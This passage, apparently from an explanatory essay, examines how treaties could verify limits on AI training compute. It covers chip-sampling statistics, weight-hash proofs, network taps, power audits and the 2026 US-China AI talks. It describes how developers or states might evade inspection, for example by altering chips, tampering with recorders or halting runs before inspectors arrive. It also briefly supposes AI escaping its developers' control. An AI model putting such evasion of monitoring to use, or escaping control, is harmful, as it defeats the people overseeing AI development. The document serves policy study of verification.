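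The result depends on two conditions that mattered less at silos. The first is that inspectors can recognise an altered chip. A covered reentry vehicle is easy to count, but a chip with altered circuits or software looks normal from outside, and testing it may require special equipment. If the test catches an altered chip only half the time, 300 checks give a 78 per cent chance of discovery, and inspectors need 600 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

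The sample also has to be spread out, which inspectors can do by choosing 300 chips from 300 different servers. H100s usually come eight to a server, so opening 38 servers and testing all 304 chips inside would save time. But if the owner had altered whole servers, this would amount to only 38 independent checks, with a 32 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

Baker's report gives a more general formula for the number of checks:

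ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of discovery, *M* is the number of chips a serious violation needs, and *N* is the total number of chips. If there were 20 million chips in the world and a violation needed 10,000 of them, inspectors would have to check about 4,600 for a 90 per cent chance of discovery. If they had to catch a violation that lasted only a month, they would need a new sample every month, or about 55,000 checks a year.

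### Checking what chips compute

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should keep evidence of their own work. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, a short fingerprint of the kind used in UNIDIR's silo scheme. The check would then run as follows:

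1. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the hashes they have saved.
3. For each hash, the developer has to identify the declared training run that produced it.
4. Inspectors rerun short parts of the declared run, starting from one saved copy of the weights, to see whether they arrive at the next one.

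A secret run on thousands of chips would leave hashes that no declared run could explain. The fourth step is meant to stop a developer from inventing a harmless run to explain them. Inspectors need to repeat only a random sample of the declared run. If it has 1,000 parts and the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false part, and rerunning it uses 6 per cent of the original computation.

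Chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, so a rerun may not match the original exactly even if the owner reported it honestly. A difference of a single digit would completely change the hash. Inspectors therefore need to control these differences or allow for them, without tolerating so much variation that an owner could cheat. The scheme also depends on chips keeping accurate records, but their owner has physical possession of them for years and could tamper with them.

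#### Six layers

Two years later, Baker and colleagues tried to design a system that would not depend on any one device. They divided the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres or scattered collections of chips remain undeclared. As with missiles, anyone who cheats will do so in the part with the weakest checks.

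Their report then describes six layers of verification. Each would cover all four parts on its own if it worked fully.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | A chip's maker or owner may have tampered with it |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The analysis is unsolved, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
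| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and the declared work has to account for the total | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

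The sensor layer works much like an audit. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 6.5 million, the developer has to explain the other 700,000. At the speed assumed earlier, those hours would be enough for a training run of 10^24 operations. An audit with a 10 per cent margin of error could miss a gap that size, so it would be useless for enforcing the MIRI cap at this site, but more than accurate enough for a cap of 10^27.

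Network taps rely on the large amounts of data that chips must exchange when training one model. Each side could distrust a tap that the other supplied, just as both distrusted foreign neutron detectors under New START. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the taps before use, and that the analysis take place on a small computing cluster that both have secured. The cluster could take in a great deal of information while releasing little more than a finding of compliance.

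Two designs from 2026 are meant to reduce how much equipment both sides have to trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps and controls on the movement of information, which would avoid relying on mutually trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the monitoring at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. One link is easier to guard than thousands of chips, and inspectors would not have to open the servers. But the link carries only what enters and leaves the clusters, so inspectors would still have to work out whether the declared computation could have produced those outputs from those inputs.

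Other groups have produced broader surveys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024), a MIRI report, covers methods for three example policy goals. Koopmanschap and Barten found up to a hundred separate measures in the report's 2025 version. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

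These designs have much in common. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six include satellites. But the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as caps get stricter.

### What engineers have built and tested

Physical inspection is the part of the method most ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as usable now, because inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre and look at its hardware. It adds that inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites earlier work on a more demanding level of assurance, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips, and monitoring that can detect active deception. The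 researchers who defined that level considered it not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Some of the chip features also exist. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which lets one party run an agreed program on another's data without seeing the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions. An ordinary customer may accept that risk, but treaty inspectors would rely on chips held by a government that is well equipped to attack them.

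Work on taps and reruns has reached the stage of small pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026 by the British engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own work and that of a startup, Lucid Computing. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, combining network taps with a method for comparing a model's outputs with those from a rerun. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

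Lucid runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices there, controls the test plan, and publishes the results even when the devices fail. Such testing matters more than a successful demonstration by the builder, because a treaty device has to work even when its owner is trying to defeat it.

A rack holds a few dozen chips, while the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands or more. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would probably remain possible to evade the chip and network layers until researchers made substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and other Western and Chinese researchers, still found in late November 2026 that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. For now, inspectors could confirm much more reliably that a data centre and its chips exist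 than what the chips have done.

### When the evidence can vanish in seconds

Loading warheads onto a missile takes hours with the silo door open, so New START's freeze could keep a base much as it was until inspectors arrived. But a data centre's staff could stop a prohibited training run and start a permitted one before the inspectors had left the airport, so the inspectors would see only ordinary chips doing permitted work.

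The proposers reply that training is slow. Baker and colleagues limit their design to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, so a device that records continuously has plenty of time to detect it. Inspectors would therefore visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the recorders, as they would have done with the sensors that Edenburn and Trost proposed for silo doors. If the recorders failed, inspecting the chips would not replace them, whereas inspectors could always open a silo and count again if its sensors failed.

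The reply is weaker for violations that need less computing. On a million H100s, a run of 10^24 operations takes less than an hour, a small fraction of a month's legitimate work. To catch it, the recorders would have to account for nearly everything the site did.

Violations are also harder to undo with AI. Removing an extra warhead makes a missile legal again, but a developer that stops a prohibited run still has the model, and can copy it onto a few storage drives and take it elsewhere. The memory-wiping tools that Amodo is developing might show that a particular machine no longer held the model, but no inspection could show that nobody had kept a copy.

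#### Limits that lose their meaning

New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as it had in 2011. A cap on computing would lose its meaning sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. If they cut the number needed by a factor of three each year, after three years a training run of 10^25 operations would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start.

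Better hardware adds to the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that abilities found only in the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

A treaty could lower its cap to keep up, but each reduction would let smaller sites break it, and satellites can't find those sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no system of this kind could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or the large experiments that lead to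 more efficient methods.

Limiting experiments has some appeal, because they use a lot of computing power. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training final models or serving customers. To verify such limits, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests reviewing training data and using programs that classify what monitored chips are doing. But developers might disguise prohibited work as permitted work. The method also assumes that inspectors have already found the vast majority of chips, and it cannot stop research in a secret data centre from being used in a secret training run.

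#### Running models as well as training them

Unlike a missile limit, which covers the weapon whether or not anyone fires it, a limit on training doesn't restrict how many copies of a model run once it is trained, or what they do. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it used for research, training and serving about a billion people. If the danger comes from a very large number of copies working at once, for instance on AI research, a cap on training would not reduce most of that danger.

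Baker and colleagues therefore include running models at large scale in their design. Inspectors could regenerate a sample of answers to check that the declared model had produced them, much as they would rerun parts of a training run. Amodo lists the related claim that a group of chips only runs models and never trains them. If inspectors could verify this, an agreement could leave most commercial services alone and focus on the chips used for development.

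But the two activities are hard to keep apart, because running models produces output that developers use as training data. A site that only ran models could pass that test without cheating while producing data for a training run elsewhere. Inspectors would have to track the data as well as the chips.

Small deployments are even harder to verify. Copies of a model that work separately need to exchange much less data than chips that are training together, so an owner can scatter them among many sites. Baker and colleagues' design mostly excludes small-scale use, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users, but they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even when few copies run. They think security features in chips and network taps might eventually cover such cases by keeping a model's weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could run it.

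## Whether states would accept inspection of AI development

Monitoring devices are useless if governments refuse to let anyone install them. In the 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker examined the objections governments had raised when negotiating nuclear inspections and asked whether each would be harder to overcome for AI. Three looked serious: inspections might expose secrets, they would cost money and interrupt work, and governments might lack the legal powers and precedents to carry them out. Baker concluded that, with preparation, none of these need be worse than the problems nuclear negotiators had already dealt with.

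This claim applies only to training runs on thousands of specialised chips, and does not address whether governments could agree on rules or would be wise to. It also depends on preparations that Baker called "tall orders". Engineers would have to find secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could later expand. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, whose data centres would be subject to inspection, but did not write on the company's behalf.

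### Company secrets

The nuclear precedents on secrecy are encouraging. Nearly every country has told the IAEA where its civilian nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Some countries have let inspectors and cameras near the centrifuges they use to enrich uranium, even though they guard the designs closely.

However, a government can order its armed forces to open a missile silo, whereas most of the largest AI data centres belong to companies, which worry about competitors and hold customers' data. AI secrets are also easier to steal. An inspector could not build a reentry vehicle after glimpsing one, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product. Looking at a rack of chips does not reveal the weights, so companies would have less to fear from visual inspection than from the devices inspectors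 wanted to attach.

Private industry has accepted inspections in the nuclear field, where the IAEA inspects many privately owned plants. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased this fear by volunteering to accept inspections of their own commercial plants. In 1998 the IAEA reported that there had been no substantiated case of it disclosing confidential information since 1970, and that no government had complained of one. The agency was judging its own record, but a government that had lost secrets would have had good reason to complain.

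In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five sets of international security agreements for lessons on AI. The agreements on chemical and biological weapons turned out very differently. Companies make most chemicals, and many chemicals have peaceful uses, as AI chips do. Yet 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets inspectors into commercial plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse.

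The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Negotiators tried to add them, but the United States rejected the proposed protocol in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, one American concern was that inspections could expose companies' proprietary information. The American ambassador Donald Mahley also objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". AI companies could raise both objections, since inspections would burden large declared data centres but might miss a small hidden one. But the convention's history also shows the danger of having no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, which Western governments learned about from defectors in 1989 and 1992.

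Governments have overcome the obstacle of private ownership in cases where inspectors could look for a few banned things and ignore the rest. Doing the same for AI depends on monitoring equipment that engineers are still testing.

### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the likely cost of inspecting AI chips with that of the IAEA's inspections, which governments already accept.

| Measure | IAEA inspections | Baker's estimate for AI |
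|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 2,900 | Roughly similar, with 100 to 1,000 large data centres to visit |
| Items examined a year | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Share of world product lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

Sales of nuclear energy make up about 0.4 per cent of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If inspections shut each nuclear plant for two days a year, the lost sales would be 0.4 × 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.002 per cent of world product.

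For AI, Baker assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 chips for a year. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, inspectors would have to check 0.023 per cent of all chips each year, however many there were. If each check took 100 chips out of service for a day, the loss of working time would be:

0.023% × 100 ÷ 365 = 0.006%

Baker then assumed that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, which makes the loss 0.006 per cent of the world economy. This is a deliberate overestimate. If the chips produced a tenth of world output, the loss would be a tenth as large.

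The assumption about the size of the violation, by contrast, lowers the estimated loss. About 1,000 H100s could reach the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 operations, in a month. To catch that, inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips, every month instead of once a year. The loss would be 120 times as large, or 0.76 per cent of the chips' working time. That is still less than three days a year, not much more than Baker assumed for a nuclear plant.

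Travelling to the sites would be a greater burden. Visiting every data centre above 10 megawatts twice a year would take 670 to 2,650 visits, fewer than the IAEA makes annually. But a cap of 10^24 would also require visits to much smaller sites. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, though many hold no AI chips. Visiting each of them once a year would take three to ten times as many visits as the IAEA makes.

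Baker described all these estimates as extremely rough. They leave out the cost of building monitoring into chips, of any slowdown it causes, and of stopping chip factories if inspectors can't check them while they run. An average also doesn't show how much a delay can matter in a race. A training run spreads one calculation across thousands of chips, so an inspection at the wrong moment might hold up all of them, and a company a few weeks ahead of its rival would probably mind that delay more than the expense of the inspection.

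### Starting with a limited system

Governments accepted today's nuclear inspections in stages. Early in the IAEA's history they would have regarded short-notice visits as an intolerable breach of sovereignty, so its first inspection system covered only research reactors. During the 1960s the system grew to cover every nuclear facility that a state declared. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with inspections of the missiles that the INF Treaty abolished, which were less sensitive, before they allowed inspections of their silos.

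Baker recommends that governments follow the same course for AI, starting with a system that has known gaps but writing its rules so that they can close the gaps quickly once they want to. Companies and officials could find out whether inspections leaked secrets while the stakes were low. The wording of the first agreement would strongly affect how quickly governments could close the gaps. IAEA members could approve new inspection technology by majority vote, but wider access took years longer because each state had to ratify an additional agreement.

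The IAEA's experience also shows the danger of this approach. Its standard 1970s agreements were not designed to find secret facilities, because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find them and that few states could build everything they needed alone. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under these agreements, without the agency noticing. The world learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors had been visiting. The discovery shocked governments into giving the agency much wider powers.

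A limited system thus left a dangerous gap for about twenty years, and governments closed it only after a near-disaster. They may not have that long with AI. A weak system could also do harm in the meantime, because each government would be tempted to cheat before the other did. But governments with no system would face the same temptation, and after a scare they would have no trained inspectors or agreed procedures to build on. Baker's advice seems sound, provided the first agreement lets inspectors investigate undeclared sites, where the IAEA's powers were weakest.

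Governments would also need new powers at home. When IAEA members negotiated wider access in the 1990s, some doubted that their constitutions would let them grant it. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring each member to pass its own laws and set up a national authority to handle inspections.

### Leaders and followers

The Soviet Union agreed to the first limits on silos after it had caught up with the United States. In 1964, when it was well behind, it rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers. China similarly cites its smaller arsenal as a reason for staying out of nuclear talks today. In AI, the United States has far more computing power than China. A freeze would keep China behind, while an equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up most of its chips.

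Rapid progress in AI makes it harder for states to accept inspection. If rivals can match the best models within a year, a government that is ahead may hope to gain a decisive advantage before any treaty takes effect, and one that is behind may expect better terms if it waits. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). During the SALT talks, the United States and the Soviet Union also knew roughly how their forces compared because they could photograph each other's silos, but governments have no comparable way to see how good a rival's unreleased models are.

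States can agree to arms limits even when their forces are unequal. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, because Gorbachev thought the agreement was worth the larger cuts. Competition would also be a weaker reason to refuse inspection if both governments believed that a certain kind of AI could escape its developers' control, since neither would expect to gain much by building it first.

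Baker pointed out in 2023 that nuclear arms control followed clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas some dangers of AI were still speculative. Governments would therefore probably tolerate less intrusion over AI, at least until the risks became more pressing. An accident could quickly make them accept more, just as Iraq's bomb programme led states to accept more intrusive IAEA inspections.

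Countries that lead in neither chips nor models would need other reasons to join. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical inspections, helps with peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement could likewise give its members access to useful applications. It could also reserve board seats for the leading powers to keep them in the agreement, as the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

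### When relations break down

Wasil and colleagues warn that agreements between two countries, like the START treaties, may collapse if relations between them break down. Russia refused to readmit New START inspectors in 2022 mainly because of the war in Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

Losing inspections might also do harm sooner with AI than with nuclear arms. Russia's missile force changed slowly enough that the State Department could still rule out a large violation in 2024, more than four years after the last inspection. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently been doubling in less than nine months. At that rate, nine months after inspectors left, more than half of it would be in chips they had never had a chance to check.

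Agreements with more members can be harder for one state to end. When the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, IAEA inspectors kept working in Iran. But in a larger group, one member may be able to block decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, makes every decision by consensus. Russia has used this to block updates to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. The OPCW can act without consensus, and in 2021 it suspended Syria's rights as a member because Syria had used chemical weapons. But the OPCW can only recommend sanctions, and Russian vetoes in the UN Security Council have helped Syria avoid being held to account.

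Governments may also want a legal way to suspend inspections. START I let a state suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its missiles and bombers to protect them in a crisis. AI powers might ask for a similar exemption for military or intelligence work, which would leave a large gap in verification if they could use it often.

### Draft treaties to halt the most dangerous development

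Many proposals would let AI development continue under rules, but others would stop the most dangerous part of it. The cap of 10^24 operations comes from one of the latter, a draft agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers know how to do so safely. Besides capping training runs and tracking chips, it would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

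Supporters of a halt argue that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control, so it would endanger everyone no matter who built it. A company or country that stopped alone would only fall behind, but a treaty would let all of them stop together. A handful of factories make all the best chips, which gives supporters an advantage that bioweapons negotiators lacked.

An obvious objection to a treaty is that inspectors could miss violations. A few hidden warheads would not upset the nuclear balance, but a single hidden training run might produce exactly what the treaty was meant to prevent. Even a site too small for satellites to find could exceed the MIRI cap within days. A government that obeyed the treaty might lose its lead to one that cheated. The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, because a few people can develop a better training method without much equipment.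 Baker adds that a treaty would work only if the countries outside it were cautious, far behind or otherwise blocked.

Even if everyone complied, a halt would also delay whatever stronger AI might contribute to medicine and science. Monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s would extend to universities and small firms, and give governments powers over computing that they could abuse.

Supporters can reply that a secret project would have few chips and staff, and could not learn from open research elsewhere, so it would advance slowly and leave time to find it. Whether that would be enough time depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. The two camps also disagree about how great the danger is. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept intrusive inspections only in proportion to the danger they see. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably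 end in catastrophe will accept major sacrifices and imperfect verification to delay it, while someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will see little benefit in the same treaty to justify those sacrifices.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026 without announcing any limit that inspectors could check. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that the new arrangements for managing trade left AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the two leaders had discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful. It credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more practical dialogue and called the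 long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

On 20 September, days before Xi came to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

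After the summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese account in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) used "AI".

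The U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents has few public rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. New START, by contrast, specified which events each side had to report and how soon.

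Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledged in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit had produced no formal AI agreement, but argued that the two governments needed a habit of talking before a crisis. The nuclear record gives this some support, since the United States promised to keep notifying Russia of missile launches even after it stopped most New START notifications.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced AI models before release. The two countries' dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

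Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, though without going into how to define it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

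The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

None of these announcements provides for inspections, declarations of chips or any other means of checking the other side's conduct. The promise about military decisions would be particularly hard to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve an attack in a demonstration, but a later software change could remove the approval step without altering anything visible.

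Sharing test methods comes closest to the limited system that Baker recommended. If American and Chinese experts then tested models side by side, they would begin to learn whether they could do so without exposing secrets. So far the two governments have discussed only comparing practices, in which case each side would test its own models and decide what to tell the other.
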